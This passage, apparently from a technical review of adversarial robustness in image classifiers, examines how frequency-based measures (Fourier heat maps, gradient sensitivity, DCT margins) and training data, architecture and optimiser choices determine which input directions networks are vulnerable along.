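A wave has an ℓ2 norm about 22 percent larger than uniform noise with the same maximum, which is far too little to explain these gaps. The attack mostly failed on MNIST, perhaps because the digits are uniform and easy to classify. The zeros for VGG on SVHN are harder to interpret, since a network that gave every image the same label would also score zero.

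On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for all images and all four networks they tested. With a budget of 10/255, the wave's fool ratio was 34.6 to 49.7 percent, compared with 8.2 to 11.5 percent for random noise. The best universal perturbations from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 45.5 to 64.8 percent, but computing them requires training images and access to a network. Doubling the budget raised the wave's fool ratio to 62.3 to 76.3 percent.

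When Tsuzuku and Sato raised one pixel at a time by the full brightness range and clipped the result, fool ratios were close to zero in every setting. The comparison with the wave is fair on CIFAR-10, where a single-pixel change has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7 and the wave has a length of about 1.5. On ImageNet, the wave is more than ten times as long as any single-pixel change, so the comparison gives little evidence about the choice of basis.

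A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was more resistant to waves and, on most datasets, was not particularly sensitive to any frequency. This fits the theory, since the network has no convolutions. But it is also much shallower than most of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution.

The maps of fool ratio by frequency also give evidence about how many sensitive directions a network has. They show hundreds of orthogonal waves that each fool a network on many images, whereas Paiton and colleagues computed each of their directions for a single image.

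### Fourier heat maps

Independently, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, developed a similar map, which has become a common diagnostic tool. They produce a Fourier heat map as follows:

1. For each frequency, build a real wave with an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed length and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel of a test image.
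3. Repeat for many images and record the network's error rate.
4. Plot the error rate as a colour at that frequency's position, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

They used perturbations of length 4 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and length 15.7 on the whole ImageNet validation set. These perturbations are large. The length used on CIFAR-10 is many times the margins that Paiton and colleagues measured for a network with standard training. A heat map therefore shows how well a network classifies images after the addition of strong, visible patterns that are not fitted to each image. There may still be short adversarial perturbations at a frequency that looks safe on the map.

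Yin and colleagues compared three versions of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The naturally trained version, which was trained without added perturbations, made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or on adversarial examples greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. When they added random noise of length 8 confined to a few of the lowest frequencies, the naturally trained network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

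On ImageNet, Gaussian noise training had the same effect on a ResNet-50. Yin and colleagues did not make an ImageNet heat map for an adversarially trained network. Their third ImageNet network was trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, and was relatively robust to both low and middle frequencies.

The heat maps help explain why a training method can improve accuracy on some damaged images and reduce it on others. Noise and blur change high frequencies more than fog and loss of contrast do. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five levels of severity for the damaged images:

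| | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Frequency does not fully explain a network's robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which is random, mostly low-frequency noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1 to 90.9 percent on the lightest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent on the most severe.

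Their explanation is that natural images hold most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but not low ones. Another likely reason is that a spectrum shows only the strength of each wave. Waves of the same strengths can form a smooth bank of fog or a random pattern, depending on how they line up. A heat map has a related limitation, because it shows the effect of each wave alone and not of combinations.

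In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues read Yin and colleagues as claiming that training on low-frequency perturbations does not protect against those frequencies. They dispute this because, in their own experiments, adversarial training at low frequencies did protect against low-frequency attacks. The two sets of results are compatible, because Yin and colleagues' network also became more robust to low-frequency waves, although it handled fog worse.

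Researchers still use heat maps to compare training methods. *FastDINOv2* (2025), which presents a faster way to train a vision model without labels, reports lower error than the original method in most frequency bands but higher error in the middle-to-high band. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the map into a single number to compare networks after most of their weights have been removed. Such an average would hide a trade-off like the one in *FastDINOv2*.

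### Measuring sensitivity from the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues use the gradient instead of added noise, converting it from pixels to waves with their basis trick. Their measure, Fourier-sensitivity, is the share of the gradient's power in each frequency band:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at an unperturbed image, and average it over the colour channels.
2. Take its Fourier transform, and square the size of each coefficient to get its power.
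3. Group the coefficients into rings by their distance k from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number.
4. Divide the power in each ring by the total power, leaving out the constant wave. This gives the shares P₁, P₂ and so on.
5. Average the shares over many images. Krishnamachari and colleagues used 1,000.

Suppose a classifier depends only on the first of four pixels in a row, with a weight of 2. Its gradient, (2, 0, 0, 0), has a power of 1 in each of the four Fourier coefficients. One coefficient is for the constant wave, two are for frequency 1 and one is for frequency 2. Fourier-sensitivity leaves out the constant wave, so it is (2/3, 1/3) for this classifier. It is undefined for the toy classifier, because all of that gradient's power is in the constant wave.

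Fourier-sensitivity describes the slope at the original image, whereas a heat map records errors after a large change. It also takes much less computation, since it needs one gradient per image, while a full heat map for 32-by-32 images requires testing 514 frequencies. But it is only a relative measure, so it can show which frequencies a network is most sensitive to, not whether the network is more robust than another. If the weight in the last example were ten times as large and the score stayed the same, the boundary would be ten times closer and the shares would still be 2/3 and 1/3.

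Grouping the coefficients into rings also gives more weight to high frequencies. The first ring contains 8 coefficients and the tenth about 60, so even a gradient with equal power at every frequency would seem concentrated away from the centre. Comparing networks on images of the same size avoids this problem.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks with standard training were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies on SVHN, and to a broad range of frequencies on ImageNet, with a peak in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. Heat maps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN agreed with the gradient measure, even though the two methods use very different perturbations.

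They also used the measure to change networks, by penalising the share of gradient power outside a chosen band during training. On CIFAR-10, penalising everything except low frequencies raised accuracy on heavily blurred images from 18.6 to 78.3 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9 to 87.1 percent. Penalising everything except middle frequencies gave the best average accuracy under single waves of length 4, at 54.3 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for standard training. PGD's perturbations changed along with the networks, and were concentrated in the middle frequencies when the network had been trained to use those frequencies.

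*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar match between sensitivity and damage in models that process both images and text. It measures the frequencies at which these models best detect faint patterns, then adds noise of equal size in different frequency bands. For the two models compared, noise reduced accuracy most at the frequencies where they were most sensitive. The paper calls this noise adversarial, but it is random noise filtered to a band, so the result does not show how the models would perform under an optimised attack.

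### The high-frequency hypothesis

Many researchers have suspected that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency noise. People barely notice fine detail, but networks can use it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet images containing only high frequencies, and it was over 50 percent accurate on such images, which look nearly blank to a person. The hypothesis suggested a simple defence: removing high frequencies with JPEG compression or blurring.

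Yin and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations on a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had relatively more high-frequency content than natural images do. This is weak evidence that the perturbations favor high frequencies, because natural images have so little high-frequency content. The perturbations' power was spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, and only about a fifth of the waves on a 32-by-32 grid have frequencies below half the maximum along an axis. A perturbation with equal power at every frequency would therefore have most of its power in fine detail. The sign step in ℓ∞ attacks adds to this effect.

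The pattern also changes with training and data. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations had a spectrum much like that of natural images, with most of their strength at low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found that on ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 64-by-64 images), the perturbations were concentrated at low and middle frequencies even with standard training. They conclude that the frequency of adversarial examples depends on the dataset. Tsuzuku and Sato had already found that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method concentrate at the frequencies a network is sensitive to, which differ between datasets and architectures.

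More recent models show the same dependence on data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports the spectra of PGD perturbations for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. It finds that the perturbations for this transformer on ImageNet have less high-frequency content than those for a standard network on CIFAR-10, and more middle-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained transformer.

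Even when an attack mainly uses high frequencies, removing them may not make a network robust. The spectrum of the attack's perturbations doesn't show whether other perturbations would also have worked. Yin and colleagues found that their naturally trained network was vulnerable to waves at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who could no longer use high frequencies could use the others. They give this as the reason JPEG compression fails as a defence.

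### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies in an adversarial perturbation reduce a network's accuracy. They made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, then removed all frequencies above a cutoff from both the adversarial examples and the original images. They compared the network's accuracy on the two sets as they gradually raised the cutoff.

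For four convolutional networks, accuracy on the adversarial images first rose with the cutoff, peaked at around 40 percent, and then fell to zero. A very low cutoff removes too much of the picture for the network to recognise it. Raising the cutoff first restores useful detail and then lets in more of the perturbation. At low cutoffs, accuracy was almost the same on the adversarial and original images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation did little harm.

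For three vision transformers, low frequencies mattered more. At low cutoffs, accuracy on the adversarial images was already 10 to 20 percentage points below accuracy on the originals, and it began to fall sooner. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with three other attacks. They conclude that attacks work mainly through middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies on transformers.

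Filtering removes parts of the picture along with parts of the perturbation. To keep the picture almost intact, Chen and colleagues also combined frequencies from the adversarial and original versions of the same image. They took the frequencies below a cutoff from the adversarial version and the rest from the original, then did the reverse. The adversarial version's middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors on a ResNet-18 with standard training, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of them on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

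It is less certain that this difference between the two architectures holds generally. On ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Image size may account for some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues tested transformers including ViT-B/16, which usually takes images 224 pixels wide. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to that width moves its content into the lowest seventh of the frequency range, which would make any perturbation of the original pixels look low-frequency.

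Chen and colleagues also suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but their experiment does not support this as a defence. They computed the perturbations against the unfiltered network, whereas a real attacker could include the filter in the gradient calculation. Even against perturbations that ignored the filter, accuracy recovered only to about 40 percent.

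### The frequencies people use

If networks are fragile because they use the wrong frequencies, making them use the same ones as people might help. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people and networks use. They showed 14 people and 76 networks grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs with noise added in one frequency band at a time. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50 percent, then fitted a bell curve to the results.

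People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could tolerate still caused the networks to fail.

Among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, Subramanian and colleagues found that the more robust ones had wider bands, although they suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust. The band's width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 66 percent of the variation in robustness within this group. Across all 76 networks, only peak sensitivity was significantly related to robustness.

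Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on 48 ResNet-50 networks that were trained differently. They found no relationship between the centre of the band and robustness. They also measured each network's reliance on low frequencies as its accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its accuracy on the originals. Networks with a higher ratio were generally more robust to PGD, but among adversarially trained networks, robustness rose with the ratio up to a point and then fell.

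Such correlations cannot show that using low frequencies makes a network robust. Adversarial training increases both robustness and reliance on low frequencies, and the two could be separate effects of the same training. To test whether one causes the other, researchers have to change the frequencies directly.

### Changing the frequencies a network relies on

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, did this for networks trained to imitate the human brain. They had earlier trained seven networks to classify photographs while also matching brain scans of people viewing images, with each network guided by a different region of the visual system. Guidance from later regions, which are more involved in recognising objects, made the networks more robust. Four control networks were trained with no guidance, random signals,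 or brain responses paired with the wrong images.

Shao and colleagues first checked whether these networks also differed in the frequencies they relied on. They attacked each network using PGD with a budget of 4/255, kept the successful perturbations, and calculated the share of their power in each frequency band. They then compared each network's change in these shares, relative to the unguided network, with its gain in robustness. The table gives the rank correlations they report as significant, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A 224-pixel image can hold frequencies of up to 112 cycles.

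| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The results were similar with other budgets, an ℓ2 attack and the fast gradient sign method. The correlation of 0.98 comes from only ten networks compared with the unguided one, so it is weaker evidence that the human band matters than it seems. The correlations are also not independent, because the shares add up to 100 percent. A network that relies less on the highest band must rely more on at least one other.

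To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and made only some frequencies useful. They used phase scrambling, which works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of a training image, which gives the strength and phase of each wave. The phase determines where the wave's peaks fall.
2. Keep the original phases inside the chosen band, and replace those outside it with random ones, blending the two gradually at the edges.
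3. Keep all the strengths and transform back to an image.

The resulting image has the same spectrum as the original, but only the waves in the chosen band still line up to form recognisable shapes. Shao and colleagues scrambled 30 percent of the training images to produce a weak bias, or 50 percent to produce a strong one, and left the test images unaltered. They trained five networks for each condition, each from a different random starting point. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, using PGD attacks on 2,500 images with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

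One condition preserved the human band. Three others preserved low frequencies. One of these kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. The other two, which used broader filters from earlier studies, also kept part of the human band.

Preserving the human band made the networks rely on it more, as intended, as shown by the larger share of the attack's power in that band. But these networks were less robust than ones with ordinary training, and the strong bias reduced robustness more than the weak one. Preserving low frequencies during training left robustness about the same or raised it slightly. Shao and colleagues then preserved the human band in some images and the lowest frequencies in others. This shifted the networks' reliance towards both bands, as brain guidance had done, but these networks were also less robust than the ordinary ones.

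A further experiment tested whether the human band is necessary for robustness. Scrambling only that band reduced robustness, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it more.

The effect sizes are also evidence against frequency as the main cause. Brain guidance made the networks clearly more robust but only slightly changed their reliance on different frequencies, whereas low-frequency training changed that reliance much more and improved robustness little or not at all. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. In support, they compared the similarities among 1,000 images in the networks' representations with those in the brain's, and found that most networks trained on scrambled images were no closer to the brain than ordinary networks.

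The experiment changed frequency reliance only through the training images. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex can prefer quite different frequencies, partly because of how they are connected, so building such preferences into a network's units might have a different effect than changing the images does. An earlier study improved robustness by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of a network, but Shao and colleagues point out that this result is hard to interpret because the layer also changes the gradients that the attack relies on.

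## How training data and architecture set the sensitive directions

A linear classifier is most sensitive along its weight vector, and training mostly puts large weights on directions that separate the classes in the training images. The architecture and the optimiser affect which of those directions a network uses, and the network can also end up sensitive along directions that carry no information about the class.

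### One informative direction among noisy ones

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used artificial 100-dimensional inputs to test the effect of the training data. One direction, u₁, separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise with a standard deviation of 1. They randomly rotated the data so that u₁ did not line up with any coordinate axis, then trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples. They used DeepFool to measure subspace margins for 1,000 inputs, and repeated the test with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table gives the median margins.

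| Search confined to | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 directions orthogonal to u₁ | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random directions orthogonal to u₁ | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| Three random directions | 27.90 | 12.08 |

The decision boundaries of the logistic regression and the network are both closest along u₁. (The classes are 10 apart along u₁ according to the paper's formula, but nine in ten inputs were between 2.39 and 2.60 from the logistic regression's boundary, which is consistent with classes 5 apart.) The network's boundary is only five times as far away in the other directions as along u₁, compared with 15 times for logistic regression, so the paper overstates the network's invariance when it calls it approximately invariant in those directions.

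The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Random directions nearly always have a small component along u₁, and that component brings the boundary closer. Measurements in many random subspaces would look similar, and none would identify u₁.

Even a linear classifier puts some weight on the noise, because a finite training set never averages it out completely. Suppose the classes y = +1 and y = −1 lie at +ε and −ε along u₁, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The weights start at zero, and one training step adds y times each of the N inputs to them:

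1. Along u₁, every example adds ε, so the weight becomes Nε.
2. Along a noise direction, the examples add random amounts that partly cancel, so the weight typically has size σ√N.
3. Over k noise directions, these weights combine to a length of about σ√(Nk).
4. The weight along u₁ is therefore (ε/σ)√(N/k) times the length of the noise weights.

With ε = 2.5, σ = 1, N = 10,000 and k = 99, the ratio is 25, so the boundary would be 25 times as far away in the noise directions as along u₁. The ratio rises with the number of examples and falls with the number of noise directions.

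### Margins at different frequencies

Nobody knows the informative directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the DCT basis as an approximation. They measured margins at different frequencies as follows:

1. Choose a square block of neighbouring waves, such as 8 by 8, on the diagonal of the DCT grid. The diagonal runs from waves with low frequencies both horizontally and vertically to waves with high frequencies in both.
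2. Run DeepFool with its perturbations confined to combinations of those waves.
3. Record the length of the perturbation, and take the median over 500 or 1,000 test images.
4. Slide the block along the diagonal and repeat.

Pixel values could leave the valid range because the aim was to measure the margin, or distance to the decision boundary, and not to produce a plausible image. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small along low-frequency directions and large along high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, they were much more even across frequencies. Different architectures showed similar patterns on the same dataset, which suggests that the data matter more than the architecture.

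To test this, they reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that low frequencies became high and high became low. This transformation is orthonormal, so it preserves ℓ2 distances between images and loses no information. They then trained new networks on the flipped images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, but the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. The architecture must therefore have some influence, although the data determine most of the pattern. Flipping lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 93.03 to 91.19 percent. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15 to 68.12 percent, but they stopped its training early to save computation.

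In a second test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed information from the CIFAR-10 training images instead of moving it, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 DCT frequencies. A DenseNet-121 trained on these low-pass images had large margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.67 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.45 percent of low-pass images correctly, because it had learned to use the high frequencies that were missing from them.

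Further training can also remove boundaries that a network already has. After a few more passes on low-pass images, the ordinary network's high-frequency margins became large too. In a related experiment, a network trained on both low-pass and high-pass images classified 57.29 percent of the high-pass images correctly. After 30 more passes on low-pass images alone, its accuracy on high-pass images fell to chance level, 10.01 percent, and its high-frequency boundaries disappeared. Another 30 passes on both kinds of image brought the accuracy back to 59.11 percent.

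This would happen less readily in a linear classifier. An image with no content along a direction produces no gradient for the weight along it, so training on low-pass images would leave the high-frequency weights in place. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would remove them only gradually. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every frequency, so adjusting the filters for low frequencies also changes their response to high ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained with weight decay, and their experiment does not separate its effect from that of the shared filters.

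### Why heat maps can show a different pattern

A Fourier heat map tests one fixed wave at a time, while DeepFool searches for the best combination of all the waves in a block. This difference could explain why the ImageNet margins are small at low frequencies even though most errors in the heat maps occur at higher frequencies.

Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 0.4. Its slopes along four low-frequency waves are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and its slopes along four high-frequency waves are all 0.9. The combined slope is 2 at low frequencies and 1.8 at high ones, so the subspace margins are 0.2 and 0.22. Adding a single wave of length 0.5, with the sign that lowers the score, changes the answer for all four high-frequency waves but only one of the low-frequency waves. The heat map would therefore show more errors at high frequencies, even though the boundary is closer in the low-frequency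 subspace.

The two tests also use perturbations of different sizes: the heat maps used waves with one large, fixed norm, whereas DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary.

### Informative directions that a network does not use

A direction can carry information about the class without being sensitive. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST images have large margins at high frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from the training images, a ResNet-18 learned to classify the remaining high-frequency patterns with 98.71 percent accuracy. The high frequencies therefore contain class information that networks trained on ordinary images mostly don't use.

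Another experiment used artificial data to test which of two informative directions a network would use. Along the first, the two classes lay at +ε and −ε, so a flat boundary could separate them. Along the second, the classes alternated at intervals of 10, so separating them took many boundaries. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and was almost invariant along the first direction. Once ε passed 0.5, it abruptly switched to the flat boundary. It classified every test input correctly in both cases.

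The switch made the network much less robust, because the alternating pattern allows a margin of 5, while the flat boundary allowed at most about 0.5 when the network began to use it. Training therefore did not lead to the direction with the larger margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that it tends to produce solutions in which straight paths connect inputs of the same class. Such a small change in the training inputs can redirect a network's sensitivity, so adversarial training can have a large effect even though it moves its inputs only slightly.

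### The architecture's preferred directions

The architecture also affects which informative direction a network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, made a separate dataset for each of many Fourier waves. Each dataset had 10,000 grey training images of 32 by 32 pixels, made of strong random noise plus either a weak wave or its negative, and only the wave's sign determined the class. The convolutional networks, except LeNet, fitted almost all the training images, but they classified new images well only for some waves. Even the large DenseNet succeeded on only a few of the datasets, and simple logistic regression did better.

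Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring pixels, were a major cause of the differences in accuracy between waves. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed these layers, accuracy became similar for all waves. Pooling can destroy information. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels turns the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0), but preserves the constant wave. More generally, pooling merges several frequencies into one, so noise from the others can obscure a wave that the averaging has weakened. Even when no information is lost, the weakened wave produces smaller gradients, so the network learns to use it more slowly.

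Neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are an orthonormal set of directions, ranked by how readily an architecture learns to separate classes along them. They can be estimated without any training:

1. Give the network random starting weights, and compute the input gradient g of its score.
2. Form the matrix ggᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels influences the score together.
3. Repeat with many sets of random weights, and average the matrices.
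4. Take the eigenvectors of the average, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. These are the NADs.

The reasoning is that a network can easily learn to tell x from x + v if its score already tends to change along v. Suppose a four-pixel network averages the first two pixels and the last two, then weights the averages by random θ₁ and θ₂ with variance 1. Its gradient is (θ₁, θ₁, θ₂, θ₂)/2. The gradient's covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1/2 for the directions (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, and zero for (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. This architecture can never use or become sensitive to a difference between the two pixels in either pair.

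To test whether NADs matter for real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added an artificial clue to every CIFAR-10 training image by replacing its content along two neighbouring NADs with values of ±0.05, using a different combination for each class. They left the test images unchanged. When the clue lay along the first NADs, a ResNet-18 relied on it and did badly on the test images. When it lay along the last ones, the network made little use of it and classified the test images almost as well as usual.

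They also rotated all the images to reverse the order of the NADs. The networks still fitted nearly all the training images, but their test accuracy fell significantly.

Neural anisotropy directions (NADs) describe which input directions a network tends to learn from, and the paper does not measure margins along them. NADs probably affect robustness indirectly, because a network becomes sensitive along the directions it learns to use. The evidence comes from convolutional networks, and much of it from linearly separable classes.

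### The optimiser

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can still differ in robustness if they were trained with different optimisers. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam and RMSProp also rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but those trained with SGD were clearly more accurate under random noise and under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The main comparison used no batch normalisation and no data augmentation except random flips.

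Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness between networks trained with different optimisers to frequencies that a network doesn't need for accurate classification. They found that removing some frequencies from the training images hardly changed accuracy, but that perturbations at those frequencies affected the networks differently depending on the optimiser. Minimising the training loss teaches a network to use the important frequencies correctly, but does little to determine how it responds to the others.

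Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, can stand in for adaptive methods when analysing how the optimizer affects robustness. Suppose a linear model must give an output of 1 for an input with one coordinate of 10 and 99 coordinates of 0.1. Starting from zero, gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the input, so the 99 small coordinates get very small weights. Sign gradient descent gives all 100 coordinates a weight of about 0.05. Both models fit the example exactly, but their weight vectors have lengths of about 0.1 and 0.5. The smallest perturbation that reduces the output to zero therefore has a length of about 10 for gradient descent and only about 2 for sign gradient descent.

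Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with three input coordinates. In neural networks, they find that SGD usually gives a smaller Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. The sign step depends on the basis, as it does in an ℓ∞ attack, so rotating the inputs could change what an adaptive optimiser learns even though it would not affect plain gradient descent on a linear model.

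### Directions in which the data vary little

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the orthogonal direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the data have variance λ along one of these components and a linear classifier gives it the weight a, that component typically moves the score by |a|√λ. Two components therefore influence the score equally when their weights are proportional to 1/√λ. A component with a hundredth of the variance needs ten times the weight, so an attacker who perturbs the input along it can change the score by the same amount with a perturbation a tenth as long.

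Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, checked this on a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST. Many components with very low variance had large weights, and weights tended to fall as variance rose. The first component was an exception, with both the largest variance and the largest weight, because it lies close to the difference between the classes' average images.

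This suggests defending the classifier by training it on only the components with the highest variance. For MNIST, 331 of the 784 components retain 99 percent of the variance. Removing the rest discards little information, and the attacker can no longer exploit the directions with the largest weights. Bhagoji and colleagues report that attackers who knew about the defence needed perturbations up to five times as large, while accuracy on unaltered inputs usually fell by 0.5 to 2 percent. A gentler version, which they call anti-whitening, shrinks the low-variance components instead of removing them. The classifier can still use these components, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights they now need.

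The principal-component argument applies only to directions that the classifier uses. It is therefore consistent with the DCT measurements, in which ImageNet margins are large at high frequencies even though natural images have little variance there. On CIFAR-10, networks use information across the whole spectrum, and their margins are about as small at high frequencies as at low ones, despite the much smaller variance.

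### Whether sensitive directions are always useful

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify images. For each class, they found the directions in which the decision boundary curves most, using much the same method as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They then projected images onto only these directions and measured the networks' accuracy.

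A fairly small number of highly curved directions was often enough to recover most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks also lay mostly in these highly curved directions. When Jetley and colleagues confined the DeepFool attack to different subspaces, it needed only short perturbations to fool the classifier in subspaces that preserved the recognisable content of the images, and long ones in the other subspaces.

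They conclude that removing the vulnerable directions must also reduce accuracy. To illustrate this, they shrank ImageNet images and enlarged them again, which discards fine detail, before giving them to the network AlexNet. The table gives accuracy and fool ratios in percent for 2,000 images, using perturbations that DeepFool computed without the resizing.

| Image width after shrinking | Accuracy | Fool ratio, original length | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
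|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

Shrinking the images seems to protect the network at first, but longer perturbations overcome most of the protection. Even at ten times their original length, the perturbations are only about 2 percent as long as the images. An attacker who accounted for the resizing could do better still by perturbing only the directions that it preserves.

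For a linear classifier, the first half of the argument is true by definition. The weight vector is the most sensitive direction, and projecting an input onto it leaves the input's score unchanged. This does not imply that every part of the weight vector improves accuracy.

*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) shows how a linear classifier can be made more vulnerable without changing its score on any natural image. If natural images do not vary along a direction u, and u·x = 0 for all of them, adding a large multiple of u to the weights keeps their scores the same but lengthens the weight vector, which shrinks the margins. For example, if the first two pixels are always equal, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) + 10(1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 give every image the same score as (1, 1, 1, 1). The weight vector's length rises from 2 to 10.2, so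 the margin of an input with a score of 0.4 falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

Tanay and colleagues did the same to the first layer of a network trained on house numbers, using 32 low-variance directions. The network's accuracy stayed at 92.0 percent, while the median length of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. They planted this weakness on purpose, so the example shows that useless directions can be sensitive, but not that ordinary training makes them so. In another experiment, they altered as little as 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, and standard training then made networks sensitive to a faint signal the attacker chose.

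### Sensitivity left over from noise

Ordinary training can also make a model sensitive in directions that carry no information about the label. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) proves this for a simplified form of linear regression. Each of the n training inputs is the sum of a shared signal vector of length √γ and its own noise vector of length √d. The noise vectors are orthogonal to the signal and to one another. The correct output is the input's component along the signal direction, divided by √γ, so it is 1 for every training input.

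Gradient descent from zero can only produce weights that are combinations of the training inputs, and these contain noise as well as signal:

1. Give every training input the same coefficient c, which is the best choice. The weights along the signal direction are then cn√γ.
2. Correct predictions require a weight of 1/√γ in that direction, so c = 1/(γn).
3. The noise vectors add up to a remainder of length c√(nd) = √(d/n)/γ.
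4. The weight along the signal is therefore √(γn/d) times the length of the noise remainder.

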